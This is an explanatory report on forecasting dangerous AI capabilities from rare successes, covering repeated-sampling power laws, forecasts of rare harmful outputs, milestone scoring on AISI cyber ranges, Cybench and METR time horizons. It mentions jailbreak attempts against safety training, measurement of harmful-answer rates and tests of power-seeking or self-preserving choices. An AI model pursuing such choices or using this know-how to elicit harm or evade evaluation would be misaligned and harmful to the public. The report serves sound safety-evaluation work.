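The 0.05% deviation highlighted in the paper's abstract is the relative error in the first row when each question has its own curve. The same method was 19% too high on Emoji Movie, where a model must name a film from a string of emoji. With one curve for the whole test, the errors ranged from 9% to 21%. These are still good results for rates well below 1%, on a task that other researchers had cited as emergent. But the largest model had only about 2.5 times the training computation of the next largest, so this was a far shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's. For questions with too few sampled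 successes, the separate curves also relied on the log-likelihood of reference answers.

Hu and colleagues first dropped 9 of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the titles were common words, such as "It", which a model could produce by accident. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on those questions. They also dropped 3 of 50 date questions because the wording gave away the answer. These exclusions seem reasonable. They would hardly have mattered in a test of strong models, but when the true success rate is 0.3%, a few guessable questions can account for most of the score.

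Eight further tasks, which asked models to continue unusual patterns, didn't fit the formula. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models had no successes even in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues call the faster rise "accelerated emergence". They prove that needing several reasoning steps can't cause it if each step follows the formula, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits how fast overall success improves. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for a task, and one that starts out worse but improves faster takes over. They fitted curves based on this idea but say they tested it only superficially. Accelerated emergence is the worrying case for a safety evaluator, because the early success rates would be measurable and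 the warning would still come too late.

Later work has put training computation and the number of attempts into the same formula. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits the negative logarithm of pass@*k* to training computation and finds that the exponent rises from 0.12 to 0.38 as *k* grows. Ten times the computation therefore removes 24% of the reducible part of that logarithm at the lowest exponent and 58% at the highest. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* likewise finds that extra attempts help more when a model has had more training. An attacker who can try many times may therefore benefit from a new model sooner than its single-attempt score suggests.

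### Why many attempts follow a power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many more problems a model solves when it gets repeated attempts. With one attempt per problem, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems. With 10,000 attempts, it solved 7.1%. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems. But no Pythia model solved a single programming problem in 10,000 attempts, so repeated sampling doesn't always find a hidden ability.

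For most models and tasks, the share of problems solved within *k* attempts roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

with *a* and *b* fitted for each model and test. The fit was visibly poor in some cases, including one model's attempts at formal proofs.

The power law is odd, because on any single problem the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the spread of difficulty. Take a test with four tasks, on which a model's success rates are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

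| Attempts per task | The 1% task | Average over all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

The single task goes from rarely solved to almost always solved within two or three rows. The average rises by about 25 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, because by the time one task is almost always solved, a harder one is starting to be solved.

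Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* when the density of tasks with success rate *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup> near zero, and under mild conditions only then. When *b* is small, a large share of the tasks are extremely hard and progress is slow. If *b* is 0.3, for example, then once most tasks have been solved, making ten times as many attempts only halves the share still unsolved. The theory also explains an exception. When researchers tried to get past the safety training of several models, success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Every prompt had succeeded against this model within the sampling limit, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the average down.

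So the power law describes a collection of tasks. An evaluator shouldn't expect it from a single simulated attack, and can't assume that the tasks in a new test will have the spread of difficulties that produces it. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers choose a range of difficulties on purpose, and that researchers are more likely to publish a tidy curve.

They recommend estimating the spread of difficulty and calculating the curve from it. On artificial data, this recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that this method consistently underestimated success at large *k*. Fitting a line was worse, and sometimes predicted that models would solve more than 100% of the problems.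 The paper's replacement method fits a standard distribution to the raw counts of successes and failures, and gives extra samples to the tasks with the fewest successes. It predicted the results of up to 1,000 attempts per task better than the older methods did. The researchers had only 10,000 attempts per task to check against, so they couldn't test it on success rates below about one in 10,000.

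### Forecasting rare harmful outputs after release

A developer has a related problem when it releases a model. A safety test may use a thousand queries, while users will send billions, so a harmful answer too rare to appear in the test may appear every day after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behavior at the scale of deployment from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly from Anthropic.

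They start with each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model answers it with the harmful behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they study how the maximum grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that the top end of many different distributions takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of them, the Gumbel form. In that case, if one query in *n* scores above $\psi_n$, then for large *n*

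$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

with *a* negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*. Suppose the line gives a probability of one in a million for the most dangerous query in 100, and one in 100,000 for the most dangerous in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then takes a sixth off the negative logarithm. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 15,000, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 3,000.

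The same line gives forecasts of the highest probability among *n* queries, the share of queries above some fixed probability, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 automatically written queries for each. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per topic, as evaluators do when they score reference answers. The Gumbel method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 250) and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel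 method.

The forecasts were off by a factor of fifty on average, though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method is therefore usually fairly good but occasionally very wrong, and a developer can't tell in advance which kind of forecast it has. With more data, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000.

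The average error in estimating the share of queries above a fixed probability was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 to 4 for the simpler method. The average error in estimating the chance of at least one harmful answer was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

To count other wordings too, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers per query and counting those that contained a revealing keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When that probability rose from below one half in the test to above one half in the larger set, the forecast was also above one half 75% of the time. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, though it covers at most 10,000 queries and somewhat more common behaviour. The Gumbel method also did better in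 an experiment on whether particular instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions.

None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and all of them drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The forecasts also cover only heavier use of one fixed model. Because refusals also lower the probabilities, the forecasts are a better guide to safeguards than to the model's underlying ability.

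*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers with less computation than sampling thousands of answers to every query. The method samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then recovers the original model's rate by weighting each answer by how much less likely the original was to write it. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. When asked each of 313 harmful requests once, one 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them, but in 10,000 tries per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another. The method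 needs access to the model's weights, and so far Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single answers, without long reasoning or tools.

### Cost, dependence and false successes

Long agent tasks are usually too expensive to repeat thousands of times. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated that AISI's network attacks cost $3,000 to $5,000 per run. At that price, the 3,000 failures needed to put a success rate below 0.1% would cost $9 million to $15 million for each model. Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts per problem when their model had to repair software using tools over many steps. Evaluators can learn more from each run by having an expert help the model when it gets stuck, or they can spend the same money on longer runs, which is a form of elicitation.

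The 3/*n* bound also assumes independent runs. If a misconfigured tool blocks the attack, every run will fail, however many there are, and the bound will apply only to a model with a broken tool. Pooling different tasks causes a subtler error. Thirty runs on each of ten tasks make 300 runs, and if all fail, the average success rate on those ten tasks is probably below 1%. But for estimating what share of such tasks the model can ever do, the sample is only ten, and the bound goes back to 26%. An attacker who learns from each failure also violates the independence assumption, and will do better than pass@*k* predicts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude this case.

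Rare successes need checking, because a model can reach a right answer by luck. PassUntil doesn't work on four-option questions because guessing already gets 25% right, which hides any small improvement. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school maths problems and found that over 90% of it was sound. On problems the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and the other three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong.

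Nobody can read millions of outputs, so the method depends on an automatic checker, which has to wrongly pass failures less often than the model succeeds. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 runs and the checker wrongly passes one failure in 1,000, about ten of every eleven recorded successes will be false. Software tests are among the better checkers available, yet Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in their software-repair benchmark had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution.

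Attackers also need a way to check which attempts worked. In one of Brown and colleagues' experiments, the share of maths problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When voting or a scoring model had to pick out the correct answer, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Someone breaking into a network finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, but a novice with 1,000 protocols for growing a virus, one of them correct, would have to test them in a laboratory.

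## Partial credit for long tasks

When a single run costs thousands of dollars, an evaluator needs to learn more from it than whether it succeeded. Partial credit measures how far a model got on a task it didn't finish. Evaluators can count the milestones a model passed, test the steps one at a time, measure how much help the model needed, or grade its final result on a continuous scale. All of these scores can rise before any run completes the whole task. Some also stall for long periods, during which evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether the model has stopped improving.

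### Counting milestones

A milestone is a checkpoint that software can confirm, such as control of a particular machine. The evaluator lists the milestones in order, records the last one a model reached in each run, and averages the results across runs.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model completes each with reliability *p*, and the run stops at the first failure. The model gets past step *k* with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*, so the average number of steps completed is

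$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{20} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{20})}{1-p}$$

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Runs that complete all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 7.9 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 12.2 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 18.0 | 82% |

In the earlier 20-step example, where a failed step didn't end the run, the same four reliabilities gave averages between 16 and 19.8. Stopping at the first failure separates the models' scores much more. When a model usually fails well before the last step, its average is close to *p*/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the score. A forecaster who saw averages of 4 and then 8 could infer reliabilities of about 0.80 and 0.90. If the error rate halved again, the next model should average about 12 steps and finish about a third of its runs.

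The average is still noisy. With ten runs, the 7.9 in the second row has a standard error of about two steps. But ten runs of that model would produce no completions more than a quarter of the time, so the step count is more informative than the number of completions.

### Results on "The Last Ones"

AISI's simulated networks (cyber ranges) are the best-documented use of milestones. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps that form a largely sequential chain. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the same test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable openly downloadable model for cyber tasks. The Decoder reports the average for GPT-5.5.

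The last column of this table is calculated by taking the reliability per step that would produce the observed average if all 32 steps were equally hard and raising it to the 32nd power.

| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions | Completion rate if steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
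| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

Where the number of completions is known, it is always lower than the calculated number. Any one of these gaps could be luck, but together they suggest that the later steps are harder. TechInformed likewise reports that the range's later checkpoints need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A forecaster who assumed the steps were equally hard would therefore have expected completions somewhat too soon.

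Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, but three of them reached step 32, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. The three completed runs account for around four of the six steps by which the average rose. Most of the rise therefore came at the same time as the completions and gave no separate warning of them, so the useful warning was Opus 4.6's average.

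Evaluators can avoid this confusion by publishing the share of runs that passed each step. They should also record why each run ended. AISI found that models kept making progress up to the token limit, so a run that ended at step 17 may have run out of tokens rather than got stuck.

### One hard step

A milestone count warns well when the steps are about equally hard. Suppose instead that step 12 of the 20-step task needs an unusual skill, and four successive models complete it only 2% of the time, however reliable they become at everything else:

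| Reliability on the other 19 steps | Average steps completed | Runs that complete all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.2 | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 8.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 1.7% |
| 0.999 | 11.1 | 2.0% |

The average rises by about two steps, then by another two, then by less than one. A forecaster would probably conclude that progress was levelling off. If the next model completes step 12 with 0.99 reliability, the average jumps to 19.7 and the completion rate from 2% to 97%. Partial credit fails here in the same way as the all-or-nothing score it was meant to improve on.

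The position of the hard step determines where the score stalls. If it were step 3, the average would stay a little above 2, and the developer might see no reason to worry. If it were step 19, the average would stay near 18, and the developer might raise the alarm years early. The danger is the same in both cases, since almost no run finishes the task.

The first version of Mythos Preview never finished "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the result did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the model was incapable of the industrial part or had not been tested on it.

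A partial score can also overstate a model's capability when a step near the top of the scale is hard, as Kimi K3's results show. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known software flaws and gives credit for 16 stages of progress in exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from GLM-5.2's 24%, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it never reached the final stage. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. Someone who saw only the 32% score might think Kimi K3 could fully exploit about a third of the flaws.

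### Testing the steps separately

An evaluator can let a model continue a task after it fails a hard step. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) does this for 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, where the goal is to find a secret string. It breaks each task into subtasks, each with its own question and answer. The model gets a limited number of moves and one submission for each question, then goes on to the next whether or not its answer was right. The last question always asks for the secret string.

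This produces three scores for the same task. The unguided score is 1 if the model finds the string without seeing the subtasks, and the guided score is 1 if it finds the string after working through them. The subtask score is the fraction of subtask questions it answers correctly. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, for a guided score of 1 and a subtask score of 0.8. The question it missed asked which file contained a certain flaw, and the next question named the file.

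These are some of the averages from 2024, with one attempt per task:

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |

The last three models each solved three of the 40 tasks without guidance, but their subtask scores differ by up to nine points. The subtask score therefore distinguishes models that tie on the unguided score, but it doesn't necessarily predict which of them will solve whole tasks first. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most subtasks but solved only four tasks, with or without guidance.

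The guided score works as a test of hints, because the questions point the model towards the right part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues rated each task by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. With guidance and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes. (The human teams had no subtasks to help them, so the times are a rougher guide to difficulty in this mode.)

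Guidance doesn't always help, though. Mixtral and Gemini did slightly worse with it, perhaps by chance or because the guided mode limited them to five moves per question. No model finished the hardest task even when the subtasks pointed to the technique it required, so an evaluator may know which step is hard without being able to break it into easier ones.

### Starting from a prepared position

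For attacks on a network, evaluators can start the model partway through, which is equivalent to moving to the next question. They set up the network as it would look after a successful step 12 and give the model whatever it would have gained by then.

In the example with the hard step, the model has a reliability of 0.99 on every other step. Out of 100 full runs, about 90 would reach step 12 and two would get past it, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about the last eight steps. If the evaluator started another 20 runs from a prepared position after step 12, about 18 would succeed. The developer would then know that a single step separated this model from a very high completion rate, which is a far more urgent finding than an average of 10.5 steps completed out of 20.

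The evaluator can then test step 12 on its own. Running one step takes much less compute than running 20, so repeated sampling becomes practical again. At a 2% success rate, 500 attempts would produce about ten successes. If earlier models had succeeded 0.02% and 0.2% of the time, larger samples would show the success rate rising while the milestone count stayed at 11.

Multiplying success rates from separate tests usually overestimates a model's chance of completing the whole task. A prepared starting position is tidier than one the model would have reached by itself, and models become less reliable as text and mistakes accumulate in their record of earlier work. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. It says that testing only individual tasks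 underestimates the risk, but such tests seem more likely to overestimate the risk from a model that passes each task separately and can't combine them.

### Counting help in bits

An expert can help the model through a hard step, instead of moving it past the step, and record how much help it needed. The number of hints is a rough measure, because one hint may help much more than another. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a more exact unit, the bit. The model proposes several possible actions, an expert picks the best one, and the evaluator calculates how many bits of information that choice contains.

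Choosing one of *N* options conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. An expert who picks one of 8 proposed actions supplies up to 3 bits, and an expert who does so at five points in the task supplies up to 15. If the model produces the right action with probability *q*, the expert will need to see about 1/*q* proposals, so the help required is about

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q}\ \text{bits}$$

A step that the model always gets right requires zero bits of help. If the steps are independent, the total over all steps equals the negative base-2 logarithm of the model's chance of completing the task alone. For the 20-step task with equally reliable steps, the total is 6.4 bits at a per-step reliability of 0.80, 3.0 at 0.90 and 0.3 at 0.99.

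This measure can track progress on a hard step even while models still fail it on most tries. If successive models find the right action for step 12 once in 5,000 tries, once in 500 and once in 50, the help required falls from 12.3 bits to 9.0 and then to 5.6. The measure is much like the log-likelihood of a correct answer, but it doesn't need a reference solution because the expert can accept any action that works.

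No expert will read 5,000 proposals for one step, so without an automatic check the method covers perhaps the last six or seven bits. Experts also differ in skill, and one who writes their own action supplies far more information than one who chooses between proposals. The safety implications of a given number of bits also depend on the attacker. A model that needs six bits of expert judgement may already be useful to a skilled criminal, but a novice wouldn't know which proposal to choose.

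### Grading the final result

Some tasks can be scored by the quality of the result. Suppose a model must speed up a program that takes 80 seconds, and an expert can get it down to 10. A model that gets it down to 40 has made one of the expert's three halvings, so it scores one third. The evaluator doesn't need a list of steps, and the model can use any method. This suits tests of AI research, where the aim is often to make something faster or more accurate. It suits network attacks less well, because the attacker either gets the data or doesn't.

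Even for an attack, though, time and cost can provide a continuous measure once models start to succeed. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The completion rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

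These measures came too late to warn anyone that a model was about to complete the range. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected models to take much longer to complete it. The completion rate went from 0% to 100% between two models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone can't show how close it came to finishing.

Scores on other tests of the same two models rose less abruptly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that average success on its multi-step scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who had only the Zero Energy result for GPT-5.6 Sol would have badly underestimated that model.

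Zero Energy also raises a problem for milestones, because AISI can list the steps of a route it planted but not those of a route it didn't plan. One solution is to define milestones by what the attacker has gained, such as the number of machines under its control, regardless of how it got there. Another is to use a branching plan. Irregular builds its scenarios around attack trees, which record what each step depends on, so that more than one path can earn credit. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* goes further by proposing a way to score whole operations that can take an expert weeks or months.

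### Choosing and weighting the milestones

An evaluator designing a new range should space the milestones by difficulty. A step that takes an expert six hours shouldn't count the same as one that takes ten minutes, so it helps to divide long steps and merge trivial ones. Expert working time is a reasonable first guide because it can be measured before any model has reached the later steps, but different things may be hard for models. On Irregular's test using real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Unless those small differences are due to chance, the labels did not match what was difficult for that model.

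If a step can't be divided, its weight should reflect how hard it is, for example by using the negative logarithm of its success rate. In the example with a 2% chance at step 12 and 0.99 elsewhere, step 12 gets 95% of the total weight. A model that stops just before it would score 55% if all 20 steps counted equally, but less than 3% with these weights. The evaluator has to fix the weights in advance, using experts or a reference model, because scores can't be compared if the weights change with every new model.

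Weighting prevents a false alarm in this example but doesn't give advance warning. The weighted score stays below 3% until models pass step 12, then jumps. Only a separate test of that step gives warning of the jump, so most of the extra runs should go to the hardest steps.

Evaluation reports should give full completions alongside every partial score. Kimi K3's results are much easier to interpret as "17 steps on average, one completion in ten" than as either number alone. The same is true of its 32% score on ExploitBench, where it finished no tasks. If a partial score rises for several generations without any completions, this suggests either that a hard step remains or that the milestones measure the wrong skill.

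### Does partial credit reward harmless progress?

Ordinary software already does many of the early steps of an attack, such as mapping a network. A model may complete the first ten steps without making anyone less safe, and a developer that reacts to each new step will soon have raised many false alarms. AISI's ranges add to this problem. "The Last Ones", for example, has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so a model can reach milestones in ways that would get it thrown off a well-defended network.

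This is a good reason not to start counting at zero. Evaluators can first run the task with existing tools or an unskilled person, then give the model credit only for progress beyond that. It is also a reason to respond to a partial score in proportion. If a developer responds to a score of 16 out of 32 steps by running more tests, a false alarm wastes some computing time and a few weeks of work.

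But an unfinished attack can still cause harm. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by using the progress a different model had left behind on a target. A weak model's partial success can therefore make the next attacker's job easier, even if neither could have completed the attack alone.

The results from "The Last Ones" also suggest that partial progress is closer to success than it sounds. Kimi K3 got one step further than Opus 4.6 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but that doesn't rule out a 10% success rate. A developer that dismissed its 16 steps as harmless may have misjudged a model that could already complete the attack in one of ten attempts.

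## Scales built from task difficulty

Evaluators can also measure progress without partial credit by scoring each task pass or fail and choosing tasks that range from very easy to very hard. Suppose the tasks in a test take a person anywhere from a minute to a month. A weak model completes only the shortest ones, and each better model completes some longer ones. The length at which models start to fail can then rise steadily for years while every model still fails the month-long task.

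### METR's 2024 protocol

METR's 2024 protocol for testing how dangerous a model could be if it acted on its own sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. METR wanted a continuous, evenly spaced metric so that developers could forecast the score and state their safety buffers in the same units. Level *L* contains tasks that take between 4<sup>*L*</sup> and 4<sup>*L*+1</sup> minutes. Fixing a problem on a Linux server is a level 2 task. A level 6 task requires a model to find a flaw in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet (a group of hijacked computers).

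The evaluator averages the model's success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages. The total, also written *L*, converts to a number of hours:

$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}$$

METR's first example is a model with these results:

| Level | Time a person needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.50 |
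| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.10 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 |

The rates add up to 3.34, so *H* is 4<sup>3.34</sup> minutes, which is about 103 minutes or 1.7 hours. A model that completed every task shorter than that and failed every longer one would get the same score. In the example, failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones.

If the next model raises its success rate to 0.75 at level 3 and 0.35 at level 4, the total rises by 0.5, which doubles *H* to 3.4 hours, although the model still scores zero on the two hardest levels. Someone who watched only the botnet task would see no change. Because each level counts equally however many tasks it contains, METR could add tasks later without changing older models' scores much.

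METR thought from the start that hours of human work were not a great measure of how hard a task is for a model, or of how much danger the ability brings. It had not weighted the tasks by their relevance to risk or checked that the score rose smoothly with effective compute. The scale's top two levels also had only one or two tasks each, or possibly one or two in total.

A single number can also hide a strange pattern of results. Another of METR's example models scores 2.8 hours, higher than the first, but fails 30% of the tasks that take a person 4 to 15 minutes. Its score is high because it completes a fifth of the month-long tasks. METR said that evaluators should treat such a profile as a red flag and assume the overall score is misleading.

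### Time horizons

A year later, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) replaced the levels with a fitted curve. The study used 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, ranging in length from one second to about 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of them, spending 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, but the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

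They then ran 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task. For each model they fitted

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *σ* is the standard S-shaped function, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The other fitted number, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model should succeed half the time. It describes how hard a task the model can do. It isn't the time the model spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

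For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15. That ratio of four to one is what the formula gives when *β* is 1 and the logarithms are natural. In that case the chance of success is simply *h*/(*h* + *t*), which makes it easy to see how a rising horizon shows up on harder tasks:

| 50% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on month-long tasks (167 hours) |
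|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 0.6% |
| 2 hours | 20% | 1.2% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 2.3% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.6% |
| 16 hours | 67% | 8.7% |

In a handful of runs, the last column would look like zero for several generations. The horizon doubles each time.

These percentages are averages over many tasks of the same length, so they can be misleading about any one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer worried about a particular two-hour attack therefore can't tell from the horizon whether the model would complete it every time or never.

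### The level is less certain than the trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the doubling time. Using only models released in 2024, they estimated a doubling time of 104 days.

Kwa's group trusted the slope more than the horizon of any one model. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to include easier ones raises every model's horizon together. The human times are also rough. The group had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

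ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of uncertainty in human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. An alert threshold is therefore more reliable if a developer sets it at a quarter of another score on the same suite than at a fixed "eight hours", because an error in the human times would affect both scores.

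Even the slope depends on the assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had horizons of between 5 and 30 minutes, so some of the early trend falls in the range where progress looked faster than it was.

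In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version with a larger task suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the recent trend looked faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, so horizons double in under four months instead of seven or eight.

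### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Timing people is slow and expensive. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, instead estimates difficulty from the test results themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied it to around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model *m* gets a capability *C<sub>m</sub>*, and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *α<sub>b</sub>*:

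$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Suppose all slopes are 1. Model A has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 88%, while Model B has taken only a hard one and scored 27%. Their scores aren't directly comparable, but a third model has taken both benchmarks and scored 95% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. By the formula, the third model's ability is 2.9 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 2.9 units harder. Model A is 2.0 units above the easy benchmark. Model B is 1.0 below the hard benchmark, or 1.9 above the easy one. The two models are therefore about equally capable, even though their scores were 61 points apart.

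A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Each benchmark separates models only while they are in the middle of its range, but the index keeps changing as models improve because usually at least one benchmark is in the right range.

An evaluator could use such a scale to forecast the score on a dangerous test, but the forecast depends heavily on the test's slope. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year. If the best model scores 23% on a test with a slope of 1, it is 1.2 units below the test's difficulty and should reach 50% in two years. If the slope is 4, a model scoring 23% is only 0.3 units below and should reach 50% in six months.

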